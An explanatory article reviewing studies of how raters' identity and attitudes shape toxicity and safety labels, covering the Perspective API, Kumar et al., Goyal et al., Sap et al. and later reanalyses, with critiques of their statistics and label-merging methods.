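# How raters' identity and attitudes shape toxicity and safety labels

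## How several people's judgments become one label

A toxicity classifier is software that estimates how likely readers are to find a piece of text abusive. News sites use it to sort reader comments for moderators, and AI developers use it to remove abusive text from training data and check what their chatbots write. To build a classifier, developers need thousands of texts that people have already judged. Research papers call these people annotators or raters, and many are paid workers recruited online.

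Several raters usually judge each text, and they often disagree. The developer merges their answers into a single label. Merging does little harm if the disagreement is random, but it does more if the disagreement depends on who the raters are, and studies have found that ratings do vary somewhat with identity and experience. The problem also affects safety ratings of chatbot replies and generated images, which developers produce in much the same way.

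### The Perspective API

The best-known toxicity classifier is the Perspective API, a free online service that Jigsaw, a unit of Google, has run since 2017. It takes a short text and returns a score between 0 and 1. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and would probably make someone leave the conversation. The service also separately scores insults, profanity, threats and attacks on identity.

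A score of 0.9 means that a reader is very likely to perceive the comment as toxic, not that the comment is very toxic, as Rieder and Skop (2021) explain in *The fabrics of machine moderation*. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) write in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that the score is not a literal percentage of readers either, because Jigsaw scaled its scores to an artificial collection that is half toxic and half not. The score also depends on which readers supplied the training labels, and Jigsaw never published the demographics of its raters.

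The tool nevertheless became a standard. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study it, and at its peak it handled 500 million requests a day. Jigsaw's Lucy Vasserman said in Tech Brew's *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023) that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had all used it to evaluate their models' output and to cut harmful training data. Two large studies of rater identity also tested it, *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, 2021) and *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Rosen and colleagues, 2022).

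Perspective closes on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* cites falling demand for a standalone tool and offers no direct help with moving to another one. After that date nobody can rerun an old test, though Hartmann and colleagues have archived scores for 5.9 million snippets of text. Tests were already difficult to repeat exactly, because Jigsaw retrained the model without clear version records. When other researchers rescored one widely used set of prompts with a later version, the number of "toxic" prompts fell by 49%. The labels will still have an influence after the service closes, because Detoxify, the most used open alternative, was trained on data that Jigsaw released for its public competitions.

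### From one comment to one label

One comment that Kumar and colleagues collected from Twitter mocked somebody as a weirdo who makes memes all day. It was labeled in a fairly typical way.

Small choices of wording in raters' instructions matter. Perspective publicly defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and also likely to drive people away. Its instructions to raters, which Rieder and Skop quote, joined the two conditions with "or", so a rater could mark a polite comment as toxic if it seemed likely to drive people away. The raters also saw each comment without the thread around it.

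Most projects also screen their raters. For *Ex Machina*, a study of personal attacks on Wikipedia, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) set ten test questions and removed anyone who got fewer than 70% right, roughly the worst 2% of raters. A test like this screens out people who aren't reading, but it can also screen out people who read carefully and disagree with the answer key. To guard against that, Goyal and colleagues left ambiguous examples about the groups they were studying out of their 50 screening questions.

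Perspective's raters used a four-point scale. Kumar and colleagues used a five-point scale, from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic", and gave each comment to five people. They chose five after a pilot in which ten people rated each of 200 comments. For each comment, they checked how many ratings it took for the share of raters choosing "moderately toxic" or worse to come within 10% of the final ten-person figure. Two ratings were enough for 37% of the comments and five were enough for 78%. This is a sensible way to save money, but it only shows how well five raters match ten from the same source, and ten people from somewhere else might have produced a different figure.

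The meme comment got two ratings of "very toxic", one "moderately", one "slightly" and one "not at all". Kumar and colleagues merged such ratings by taking the median, the middle rating when all five are put in order, which here is "moderately toxic". To test Perspective they needed a yes-or-no label, so they counted a comment as toxic if its median was "moderately toxic" or higher. The meme comment only just counts as toxic, and would have counted as benign if the middle rater had chosen "slightly". Yet it gets the same label as a comment that all five raters found extremely toxic.

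In the last step, the developer trains a model on the texts and labels, adjusting it until its outputs come close to the labels. Wulczyn and colleagues tried this with two kinds of label. If seven of ten raters saw an attack, the first label was "attack" and the second was 0.7. In their best design, the model trained on shares was much better than the one trained on majority votes at ranking comments by how many raters objected (a rank correlation of 0.68 against 0.59). More surprisingly, it was also slightly better at predicting the majority verdict, because the shares kept useful information that the majority vote discarded.

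A share is still a merged label, because it records how many raters objected but not which ones. Whoever uses the finished classifier usually adds a second cut-off, such as calling everything that scores above 0.7 toxic. Hartmann and colleagues found that papers often don't report this cut-off.

### Why raters disagree

Researchers classify the causes of disagreement in different ways. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026), for example, lists five sources of problems with ratings. For toxicity, the most important distinction is between carelessness, ambiguity and systematic difference, because hiring more raters corrects only for carelessness.

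Some raters make mistakes because they are tired, hurried or clicking through for the money. A majority vote reduces these errors, provided that raters make them independently and less than half the time. For example, if every attentive reader would call a comment toxic but each rater mislabels it 20% of the time, the majority label is right 94% of the time with five raters and 99% of the time with eleven.

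Ambiguity comes from the item or the task. Raters may be unable to tell whether a remark is sarcastic or sincere without seeing the thread, or the instructions may not cover the case. If readers of every background split evenly over such a comment, the majority label is as random with 501 raters as with five. Adding raters measures the split more precisely but doesn't resolve it, though clearer instructions or more context might.

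When raters differ systematically, the comment may be perfectly clear to all of them, but they judge it differently because of who they are or what they believe. Adding more raters from the same mix will reproduce the same division. Some stable habits don't have this effect, since one unusually strict rater will average out against a lenient one. The problem arises when many people share a tendency but make up only a small part of the rater pool, the set of people from whom a project draws its raters.

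It is hard to say how much real disagreement comes from each cause. Research reviewed in *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) found that raters contradict their own earlier answers about 25% of the time across four language tasks. Carelessness probably explains part of that, though an ambiguous item could also make someone waver. But carelessness clearly doesn't explain all disagreement. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski studied a different task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, and found that disagreement persisted as more ratings came in, according to *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026). Plank (2022) notes that about 20% of the sentence pairs in the same study had a second distinct cluster of answers. That rules out pure noise, but two clusters could come from two readings of an ambiguous sentence as easily as from two kinds of reader. For offensive language, Xu and Jurgens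 report that *Why Don't You Do It Right?* (Sandri, Leonardelli and colleagues, 2023) sorted the reasons for disagreement and found that subjectivity was the dominant one.

### An invented comment about a minority

This invented example uses deliberately stark numbers. A comment targets a group that makes up 13% of the rater pool, and 80% of raters in that group call it toxic, compared with 20% of the other raters.

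The chance that a randomly chosen rater says "toxic" is then

0.13 × 0.80 + 0.87 × 0.20 = 0.278.

If a project draws five raters at random and uses the majority vote, the comment is labeled "toxic" only when at least three of them call it toxic. Each randomly drawn rater has a 0.278 probability of doing so, which means the comment gets the label about 14% of the time. If all five raters come from the targeted group, it gets the label about 94% of the time.

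| Raters | Chance that the majority says "toxic" |
|---|---|
| 5 at random | 14% |
| 11 at random | 6% |
| 21 at random | 1.5% |
| 5 from the targeted group | 94% |

Hiring more raters at random makes things worse from the targeted group's point of view, because the label "not toxic" becomes more certain without becoming more representative of the people the comment is about. About half of all random five-person panels contain no member of the group, and fewer than 2% have a majority from it. Reporting the share of raters who call the comment toxic, instead of the majority vote, also hides the group's view. As the panel grows, that share settles at 28%, which looks like mild disagreement and doesn't show that the figure within the group is 80%.

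The opposite error is also possible. If the two percentages were reversed, so that outsiders objected to a phrase that most of the group considered harmless, a random panel of five would call it toxic 86% of the time.

The random panel's label of "not toxic" accurately reflects what most people in the pool think. We still have to decide whose judgment should count when a comment is aimed at only a few people in the pool, and adding more raters can't settle that.

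### Agreement statistics and odds ratios

Papers usually summarize disagreement with an agreement statistic such as Cohen's kappa, Fleiss' kappa or Krippendorff's alpha. On each of these, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. Correcting for chance matters because two raters who each call a random 10% of comments toxic will agree on 82% of them. Wulczyn and colleagues got an alpha of 0.45, in line with other crowdsourced studies of toxic behavior online. A value that low could equally result from careless raters, ambiguous comments or systematic differences between raters. If every rater, in or out of the targeted group, had a 27.8% chance of calling a second comment toxic, that comment would draw the same mix of answers as the invented comment above, and the same level of agreement. To tell the two comments apart, a researcher needs disaggregated ratings,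 which keep each rater's own answer, and some facts about the raters. Asking the same people again later also helps, because it exposes those who answer at random. But Harvey and colleagues note that only 56 of more than 80,000 language-processing papers in one large archive report doing this. They also describe managers who took widespread disagreement for error and refused to pay large numbers of raters. High agreement doesn't prove quality either, because raters can share a mistake.

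The studies of rater identity mostly report their results as odds ratios. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 30% of one group's ratings are "toxic", the odds are 30/70, or about 0.43. If another group's figure is 41%, the odds are 41/59, or about 0.69. Dividing 0.69 by 0.43 gives an odds ratio of about 1.6. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference. The second group's 41% is only about 1.4 times the first group's 30%, so an odds ratio of 1.6 does not mean "60% more likely".

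For the invented comment, the odds are 4 in the targeted group and 0.25 outside it, a ratio of 16. The largest odds ratio that Kumar and colleagues found between any trait and an overall verdict of "toxic" is 1.84, so real differences between groups are, on average, much smaller than in the example. But their figure is an average over a large and varied collection of comments, and a wide gap on the few comments that concern one group could easily have little effect on it.

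## Two large studies of rater identity: Kumar et al. and Goyal et al.

Kumar and colleagues accepted anyone who signed up, asked them about themselves, and looked for traits associated with stricter ratings. Goyal and colleagues recruited people by identity and had each group rate the same comments, which makes it easier to see where the groups differ.

### 17,280 raters and a random comment

Kumar and colleagues recruited 17,280 US residents on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and paid them a dollar to rate 20 comments. The 107,620 comments came from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. The survey didn't define toxicity and asked raters how toxic they "personally" found each comment. Two groups' ratings could therefore differ because they read a comment differently or because they mean different things by "toxic".

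Most comments on these sites are harmless, so with a random sample Kumar and colleagues would have spent most of their money on comments that nobody objects to. They picked comments by Perspective score instead. In a pilot, raters agreed least about comments scoring between 0.5 and 0.8, so half of the final collection comes from that range. All five raters gave the same rating to only 15% of comments, partly because the collection deliberately favors contested comments and partly because even four ratings of "not at all toxic" and one of "slightly toxic" count as a disagreement. On 7.5% of comments, the ratings had a variance of 3 or more on a scale from 0 to 4, which is possible only if at least one rater chose "extremely toxic" and another chose "not at all toxic".

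To see which raters were stricter, Kumar and colleagues fitted a regression that estimates how each trait changes the odds of a rating of "moderately toxic" or higher, holding the other traits constant. Odds ratios are hard to picture without a base rate, so the last column below applies each one to a base rate of about 29%. This is the share of individual ratings at or above "moderately toxic" implied by the accuracy figures in *Venire* (2024), a study of a tool for comment moderators that uses the same data. The column is only a rough guide, because 29% is the average over all raters and not the rate for any one comparison group.

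| Rater | Compared with | Odds ratio | 29% becomes about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion very important | Religion not important | 1.84 | 43% |
| LGBTQ+ | Not LGBTQ+ | 1.64 | 40% |
| Has been a target of similar comments | Has not | 1.48 | 38% |
| Parent | Not a parent | 1.33 | 35% |
| Aged 18–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.24 | 34% |
| Racial or ethnic minority | Non-minority | 1.13 | 32% |
| Conservative | Liberal | 1.02 (not significant) | 29% |
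| Woman | Man | 0.95 | 28% |
| Has seen similar comments | Has not | 0.78 | 24% |

An LGBTQ+ rater rates roughly 40 in 100 comments as toxic, compared with 29 for an otherwise similar rater. With this many raters, the difference is far larger than chance would produce, but LGBTQ+ raters still rate most comments "not toxic". The small figure for race is hard to interpret because "minority" combines Black, Hispanic, Asian and other raters, and opposite tendencies among them would cancel out.

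Kumar and colleagues write that gender made no significant difference, but their appendix gives p-values of 0.001 for women and 0.003 for non-binary raters, both below the study's cut-off of 0.01. The gap for women is small, at about one percentage point. Non-binary raters called noticeably fewer comments toxic than men did (odds ratio 0.71), but they made up only 1% of the sample.

The two results about experience are less reliable than they look, because the survey asked people whether they had been the target of comments "similar to the ones you reviewed" after they had finished rating. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that someone who has just called many comments toxic may be more likely to say yes. They suggest that people who often witness abuse become desensitized to it, which would explain the 0.78. But people who find the comments ordinary may also be more likely to remember seeing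 others like them.

LGBTQ+ raters seem to apply a stricter standard in general, although the suggested explanation for their ratings is that they notice abuse that other people miss. If they mainly noticed attacks on their own community, you'd expect them to stand out most in their use of the label "identity attack". But among comments that a rater already found toxic, being LGBTQ+ multiplied the odds of that label by 1.27, the smallest increase for any of the five labels. The largest was for threats, at 1.87. However, "identity attack" covers attacks on every group, so this result may hide a greater sensitivity to attacks on LGBTQ+ people.

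Raters' opinions about who is most responsible for dealing with a toxic comment were also associated with their labels. Compared with raters who named bystanders, those who named the sender had 0.62 times the odds of calling a comment toxic, and those who named law enforcement had 1.28 times the odds. The odds for the law enforcement group were therefore about 2.1 times those for the sender group, a wider gap than any in the table.

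### A threshold for each person

Kumar and colleagues also compared Perspective's scores with their raters' labels, counting a score above 0.75 as "toxic". Perspective matched the raters' merged label on 98% of the comments it scored below 0.1, but on only 37% of those it scored between 0.8 and 0.9 and 51% of those it scored 0.9 or more. Of the 100 comments whose toxicity Perspective most overestimated, 82 contained profanity that raters didn't mind, such as "holy shit, you are perfect!", which scored 0.83. Of the 100 whose toxicity it most underestimated, 39 were identity attacks.

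Part of this mismatch comes from the choice of cut-off, because Perspective got no credit for flagging comments with a median rating of "slightly toxic". The test also used the merged label, so it measures how well Perspective matches the typical panel, not how well it matches any particular group.

In their tuning test, Kumar and colleagues switched from toxicity to whether a rater wanted to see the comment, and looked for the Perspective score above which comments were best treated as unwanted. Accuracy was 0.37 with one threshold for everybody and averaged 0.68 with a separate threshold for each person, which is the 86% improvement reported in the abstract. Separate thresholds for demographic groups helped much less, changing accuracy by between about -3% (for race) and +21% (for age). Thresholds by LGBTQ+ status made no difference, despite the odds ratio of 1.64.

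The 86% needs a lot of care. An accuracy of 0.37 on a yes-or-no question is worse than a coin toss, and somebody who reversed every one of the baseline's verdicts would score 0.63. The baseline is this bad because Kumar and colleagues chose thresholds by the F1 score, a measure that rewards catching unwanted comments but gives no credit for correctly leaving the others alone. When a score is a weak guide to what people want to see, the best F1 comes from flagging nearly everything. Against 0.63, the personal thresholds gain five percentage points. (They could have gained more, since Kumar and colleagues picked those by F1 as well.)

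The 0.68 is also a problem because the paper describes no held-out comments, so each person's threshold seems to have been tested on the same 20 or so comments used to set it. With so few comments, some threshold will usually fit well by luck. Anyone who objected to nothing got a threshold of 1.0, which flags nothing and is therefore necessarily right about all of that person's comments. For another 21.6% of people, the best threshold was zero, which flags everything. These extreme thresholds reflect how often a person objects, and they would work about as well if Perspective's scores were random. The group thresholds were based on thousands of ratings and had far less room to fit by luck, so the comparison favors the personal thresholds. People within a group probably do differ more than the groups do, but this test can't show by how much.

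### Three pools, one set of comments

Goyal and colleagues, who worked at Google and Jigsaw, had a vendor recruit three pools of US raters aged 18 to 35. One pool was African American, one was LGBTQ, and the third was a control pool of people who were neither. Anyone who was both went into only one pool. All three pools rated the same 25,500 comments from Civil Comments, an archive of about two million comments on news articles. A third of the comments mentioned African Americans, a third mentioned LGBTQ people, and a third were a neutral sample. Each pool gave every comment five ratings, for a total of 382,500.

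These raters had Perspective's definition to work from. The odds ratios compare the control pool with each of the other pools, so a ratio below 1 means the control pool used the label less often.

| Label | Control against LGBTQ | Control against African American |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.957 | 0.986 (not significant) |
| Identity attack | 0.905 | 0.942 |
| Insult | 0.930 | 1.066 |
| Profanity | 0.957 | 0.954 |
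| Threat | 0.820 | 0.714 |

The LGBTQ and control pools called comments toxic at nearly the same rate. If LGBTQ raters called 29% of comments toxic, the control pool would call 28% toxic. The difference looks larger for threats, but the pools differed sharply about threats on at most 0.5% of comments.

Even these small differences are less certain than the p-values suggest. The study used hundreds of raters, so each must have judged several hundred comments on average, and a few strict people could shift a whole pool. Goyal and colleagues put rater IDs into their regression, but its overall test has only three degrees of freedom, too few to give every rater a separate term. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) found that results look more significant than they are when the analysis ignores that the same raters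 judged many comments. They used Kumar's ratings to simulate comparisons between a good model and a slightly worse one. They needed 500 ratings to tell the two apart by accuracy when they ignored which raters had judged which comments, and 2,500 when they kept each batch of 20 comments with its raters.

Goyal's odds ratio for LGBTQ raters is about 1.04 when inverted to match the direction of Kumar's, which is 1.64. The studies used different comments, but screening may be a bigger reason for the gap. Goyal's vendor showed candidates an explanation whenever they got a screening question wrong, required a score of 75% and then took the highest scorers, a process that teaches everyone the same standard. The screening left out ambiguous examples about the two groups, which protects raters' judgments on those topics but not a general strictness, and general strictness seems to be what sets Kumar's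 LGBTQ+ raters apart.

The two studies also measure different gaps. Kumar et al.'s 1.64 is adjusted for religion and parenthood, while Goyal et al. compared their pools without adjustment. LGBTQ people are probably less likely to be religious or to be parents, and both traits are associated with stricter ratings, so the unadjusted gap in Kumar et al.'s data is likely smaller than 1.64.

### Comments that divide the pools

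An average difference near zero can hide large differences in opposite directions. Goyal and colleagues averaged each pool's five ratings of a comment, on a scale from -2 ("very toxic") to 1 ("not toxic"). The African American pool's average differed from the control pool's by at least one point on 12.4% of comments, and the LGBTQ pool's did on 12.5%. Differences in each direction were about equally common, though the control pool found more toxicity on these comments.

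One commenter said that a news story had failed to mention that the killer was black and the victims white, and added "Jus' sayin'". All five African American raters called this toxic, and none of the control raters did. Another commenter wrote, "I feel the same fear for the gay members of my family." Four of the five control raters called this toxic, and none of the LGBTQ raters did. The African American raters may have heard a familiar insinuation about black crime in the first comment, while the control raters may have reacted to the words "fear" and "gay" in the second and missed the sympathy.

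But five ratings are few, and Goyal and colleagues didn't check how often two sets of five from the *same* pool would differ by a full point. If a pool splits evenly over whether a comment is toxic, two random sets of five ratings will differ by a full point or more roughly 11% of the time. If only one rater in ten calls it toxic, they will do so about 1% of the time. Most comments in the collection were fairly mild, so chance probably doesn't produce the whole 12%, though it could easily produce a good part of it. Even a complete reversal, where all five raters in one set say "toxic" and none in the other do, would happen by chance in about one in 500 evenly split comments, and Goyal and colleagues chose their examples from the 100 comments with the widest gaps.

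Dutta, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Modeling subjectivity (by Mimicking Annotator Annotation) in toxic comment identification*, supply a baseline that was missing for Goyal's full collection, which is how much raters in the same pool agree with each other. On a chance-corrected scale, agreement about toxicity was between 0.20 and 0.27 within each pool and between 0.18 and 0.21 across pools. Agreement between the control pool and the African American pool was 84% of the agreement within pools, and between the control pool and the LGBTQ pool it was 82%. So identity adds some disagreement, but most of the disagreement is already present among people of the same identity.

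Dutta and colleagues also compared the control pool's ratings with 2017 ratings of the same comments by a general crowd not selected by identity. Agreement between the control pool and that crowd was only 65% as high as agreement within the two groups. Hiring a different crowd at a different time, with different screening, apparently changed the ratings more than recruiting African American or LGBTQ raters did.

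Goyal and colleagues recommend specialized pools above all for comments that mention an identity. They point out that 71% of the divisive comments did so, against about 50% of the comments on which the pools' averages were identical. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because they had picked two-thirds of the collection for mentioning one of the two groups, so 71% is barely above what a random draw would give. The 50% is below that rate, but this may only mean that comments about race and sexuality are more contentious for everybody. To show that such comments divide the pools in particular, one would need to know whether they also cause more disagreement within each pool.

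### A model for each pool

Goyal and colleagues then trained three copies of BERT, a standard language model, each on the ratings from one pool. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen toxic comment above a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. HateCheck is a suite of tests for hate speech detectors, and the synthetic set contains artificial sentences.

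| Test set | LGBTQ model | Control model | African American model | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateCheck | 0.792 | 0.746 | 0.709 | 0.664 |
| Civil Comments | 0.869 | 0.903 | 0.914 | 0.974 |
| Synthetic | 0.987 | 0.973 | 0.972 | 0.994 |

On HateCheck, the LGBTQ model did best, and all three models beat Perspective with far less training data. On Civil Comments, the three models rank in the opposite order. Neither ranking supports strong conclusions, because Goyal and colleagues trained only one model per pool and give no margins of error. The Civil Comments test is also limited because its labels come from the general crowd, so a high score means agreeing with that crowd. It remains untested whether a model trained on LGBTQ raters predicts the judgments of *other* LGBTQ raters better than the control model does.

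The models' scores for harmless sentences that mention identity groups are more suggestive. Toxicity models often score such sentences highly just because they contain a word like "gay". The control model had this problem with "gay", "queer", "homosexual" and "muslim". The LGBTQ model did better than the control on all four, though only slightly on "gay", while the African American model did better on "muslim" and worse on "gay" and "queer". One would expect this pattern if control raters tend to misread sympathetic remarks about gay people, as they seem to have done with the comment about fear.

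### Small averages and divided comments

In both studies, the average differences between identity groups are small or modest, and the large disagreements are concentrated in particular comments. Neither study can be used to identify reliably which comments divide people *by identity*. Kumar's panels of five were random, and 16% of the raters were LGBTQ+, so about four in ten panels would have had no LGBTQ+ member. Goyal's design can reveal splits between pools on individual comments, but five ratings from each pool are too few to show that a given split would happen again.

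More ratings on fewer comments would help. In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) used simulations fitted to Kumar's data and several other datasets to study a related problem, how to tell whether one model is better than another. They found that even five to ten ratings per item are too few for many common measures, and that, on a fixed budget, researchers can get more repeatable results by collecting as many as 100 ratings for each of a smaller number of items.

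## Attitudes or identity: Sap et al. and later tests of what predicts a rating

Kumar et al. and Goyal et al. mostly recorded who their raters were. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap et al. (2021) also measured what raters believed, and chose posts where they expected those beliefs to affect the ratings.

### Seven attitudes and three kinds of post

In the first study by Sap et al., 641 US raters from Mechanical Turk judged the same 15 posts. About 85% of the raters were white and 13% Black, and liberals outnumbered conservatives two to one. Five posts were anti-Black but contained no swearing, such as "I don't like black doctors, it's just my preference". Five were harmless posts in African American English (AAE), a family of dialects of US English that raters and classifiers often misread as toxic. The last five were harmless but vulgar, including a complaint about mosquito bites. Raters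 said how offensive and how racist they found each post. Sap and colleagues defined neither word because they wanted personal reactions.

The raters then filled in seven attitude scales:

- valuing the freedom to say offensive things
- believing that hate speech harms the people it targets
- "racist beliefs", measured by agreement with statements such as "Discrimination against racial minorities is no longer a problem in the United States"
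- traditionalism, meaning respect for elders, duty and custom
- language purism, the belief that there is a proper way to use English
- empathy
- altruism, which here consists of two questions about social justice and equality and is therefore fairly political

The table gives the correlation between each attitude and a rater's average rating of the five posts of each kind. Correlations range from -1 to 1, and a dash means Sap and colleagues found no significant correlation.

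| Rater's attitude | Anti-Black posts: how racist | AAE posts: how racist | Vulgar posts: how offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | -0.57 | 0.09 | – |
| Hate speech is harmful | 0.53 | – | – |
| Values free offensive speech | -0.47 | – | – |
| Conservative | -0.44 | 0.08 (borderline) | 0.17 |
| Altruism | 0.44 | – | – |
| Empathy | 0.29 | – | – |
| Traditionalism | -0.24 | – | 0.25 |
| Language purism | -0.17 | – | 0.11 |

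The correlation of -0.57 is large, and means that scores on the racist beliefs scale account for about a third of the variation between raters in how racist they found the anti-Black posts. The rater's race made no significant difference to these ratings. It made a small difference to how offensive raters found the same posts, which Black raters scored 3.85 on average and white raters 3.59 on a five-point scale. The two groups overlap so much that a randomly chosen Black rater would give a higher average than a randomly chosen white rater only about 58% of the time.

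The attitude correlations are probably stronger than they would be in ordinary labeling. Averaging each rater's scores over five posts reduces random variation, so the correlation with any single rating would be lower. Raters also answered the attitude questions after judging the posts, and some may have tried to make their answers consistent with their ratings.

Conservatives were more lenient than liberals about anti-Black posts but stricter about vulgar ones, so a general difference in strictness can't explain their ratings. In a collection with both kinds of post, these differences would partly cancel out, which may be why Kumar and colleagues found almost no overall difference between the two groups.

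The AAE results are much weaker. Racist beliefs account for less than 1% of the variation in ratings of how racist these posts were, and none of the variables tested predicted ratings of how offensive they were. Sap and colleagues had expected white raters to rate AAE posts more harshly than Black raters did, but the two groups' ratings didn't differ.

The first study used only five posts of each kind, so Sap and colleagues ran a second with 571 posts from existing datasets and 173 raters. About six people rated each post: two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black raters. To save time, the study asked only one question per attitude. Raters with more racist beliefs again found anti-Black posts less racist, and those who thought hate speech harmful found them more racist. Conservatism had no significant effect on these ratings, though Sap and colleagues had predicted one.

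Conservatives rated the AAE posts as more offensive and more racist, especially when a post contained a reclaimed form of the n-word. Some of these posts also contained swearing, which may explain part of the offensiveness result. Oddly, people who valued the freedom to say offensive things also rated the AAE posts as more racist. Sap and colleagues suggest that some raters associate the dialect with Black people and regard any reference to race as racist. Black and white raters again gave similar ratings.

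### The dispute over the racism scale

The questions about racist beliefs come from the Modern Racism Scale, which the psychologist John McConahay published in 1986. An obvious objection is that the scale counts conservative opinion as racism. One of its statements is that minorities are getting too demanding in their push for equal rights. Among Sap's raters, scores on the scale correlated with conservatism at 0.70.

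A defender of the scale can reply that few people now admit to racism, so prejudice tends to appear as resentment of what minorities ask for or receive. On that view, a working scale would overlap somewhat with political opinion.

We can use the published correlations to roughly separate the effect of racist beliefs from that of politics. Holding politics constant weakens the correlation between racist beliefs and racism ratings of the anti-Black posts only from -0.57 to about -0.41, while holding racist beliefs constant weakens the correlation between conservatism and those ratings from -0.44 to about -0.06. So the racist beliefs scale captures something that political leaning doesn't, and conservatives who score low on it seem to rate these posts much as liberals with the same score do. The comparison probably overstates the scale's advantage a little, because five questions measure an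 attitude more precisely than a simple political label does. It also can't show whether "racist" is the right name for the attitude.

A second objection, that the scale overlaps with the posts, is harder to answer. One of the anti-Black posts says anti-Black racism isn't "that big of a deal", which is close to the scale's statement that discrimination is no longer a problem. People who agree with the statement will tend to agree with the post, and people rarely call their own opinions racist. To some extent, then, the -0.57 shows only that raters don't condemn views they share.

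That makes it a poor explanation of why people rate as they do, but it still matters for building datasets. If raters excuse views they share, a post's label depends on how many raters hold the view it expresses. Separate correlations for each post would show how much of the result comes from this overlap, since the post about black doctors doesn't resemble any of the statements.

### A pilot test of Perspective

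Sap and colleagues also checked whose ratings Perspective matched best. On anti-Black posts, its scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of people who scored above average on racist beliefs, and at 0.17 with the ratings of people below average. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.056), and Sap and colleagues call the exercise a pilot.

They nevertheless conclude that Perspective seems to underestimate the toxicity of anti-Black posts much as the high scorers do. The correlations don't support this conclusion, because they show only whether scores and ratings rise and fall together, not whether either is too low. Low scorers may also have rated nearly all of these posts as very racist, which would leave little variation for Perspective's scores to correlate with. Perspective also predicts toxicity, so racism ratings are an imperfect test of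 it.

### A baseline for every rater

In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) set out to fix a statistical weakness in most studies of rater identity, which is that a few strict raters could shift a whole group's average. POPQUORN, a collection of 1,500 Reddit comments, has this problem, as Goyal's study does, because its roughly 13,000 offensiveness ratings come from only 262 people. Maurer and colleagues therefore estimated how strict each rater is in general and used that as the rater's baseline. This let them check whether groups differ by more than you'd expect from the individuals who happen to be in them. They also gave each comment a baseline, because some comments are worse than others.

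In POPQUORN, adding rater baselines barely changed the estimated gaps between groups, but every gap that had been statistically significant no longer was. With baselines for comments only, Black raters gave ratings 0.18 points higher than the reference group, with a p-value of 0.00004. With rater baselines added, the estimated gap was 0.19 points, but the standard error was about 3.5 times larger and the p-value rose to 0.24. The sample of 262 people was too small to tell whether the gaps were real.

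Kumar and colleagues didn't use rater baselines either. But they had roughly 2,800 LGBTQ+ raters, and an odds ratio of 1.64 in a sample that size would almost certainly survive a similar correction, though their smallest effects might not.

Maurer and colleagues then tested rater traits, hundreds of text features, and combinations of the two as predictors of ratings in four datasets, including Kumar's. Their method pushes small or uncertain effects toward zero, and they counted an effect only if its 90% interval excluded zero. In POPQUORN and in a collection of hate speech ratings, no rater trait met this threshold on its own. In D3CODE, a set of toxicity ratings from several countries, they split the raters into random halves, and one trait met the threshold in both, an attitude measured by how much importance a person places on protecting others from harm.

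Maurer and colleagues analyzed three subsets of Kumar's data, and only two rater variables remained predictors of the rating in all three: whether the rater was fine with seeing the comment and whether the rater thought it should be removed. Maurer and colleagues treat these as attitudes toward a particular comment, but the answers come very close to restating the rating, since the same person is judging the same comment again. Nobody could use these answers to predict a rating in advance, because the rater has to read the comment before giving them.

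Including these answers also makes identity look less important than it is. If LGBTQ+ raters find a comment more toxic, they'll probably also be more likely to want it removed. Once the analysis accounts for that, little of the group difference remains. So the groups may still differ even though no identity effects remain in Kumar's data.

Among the surviving combinations, hateful words in POPQUORN raised older raters' ratings more than younger raters'. In the hate speech collection, older conservatives gave lower ratings than younger conservatives, while older liberals gave higher ratings than younger liberals. An analysis of age alone would average out these differences, much as pooling anti-Black and vulgar posts would hide how conservative raters in Sap et al. differed from others.

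Some of these combinations will be flukes, since each analysis tested hundreds of possible effects. About half of the surviving effects in D3CODE appeared in only one of the two halves of the raters. In the hate speech data, Hindu raters seemed lenient about slang and misspellings, but Maurer and colleagues traced this result to which comments those raters happened to receive.

### Which groups explain split ratings

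Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, looked instead for identity effects in comments whose ratings form separate clusters. They started with a score that is 0 when a comment's ratings form a single peak and 1 when they form two separate peaks of equal height. The comment about the meme-making weirdo scores 0 because its ratings form one peak, even though they range from "not at all toxic" to "very toxic". A comment with three ratings of "extremely toxic" and two of "not at all toxic" scores 0.67.

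To see whether a group helps explain the camps, they compare how split its members are with how split random sets of raters of the same size are. If all women found a comment toxic and all men found it harmless, the women's ratings would be united while a random set's would be split, which would suggest that gender explains the camps. The result is near 0 if the group is no different from a random set. The paper's formula and its explanation give opposite meanings to a positive number, so only the sizes of the numbers below are safe to interpret, not their signs.

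In Kumar's data, the value for Black raters was 0.21, while those for men and women were about 0.04 and not significant. The pattern was nearly reversed in Sap's data, with values of 0.24 for women, 0.09 for men and almost exactly zero for white raters. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos also found effects of race in two sets of chatbot safety ratings and of gender in one of them. They conclude that race and gender consistently cause polarization, but it would be fairer to say that one or the other usually has an effect.

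The largest value, 0.53 for transgender raters in Kumar's data, comes from just 31 cases. Most comments in that dataset have five ratings, so very few can have several transgender raters to compare. The sample also included a few comments with implausibly many ratings, up to 650, which Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos think are probably data errors.

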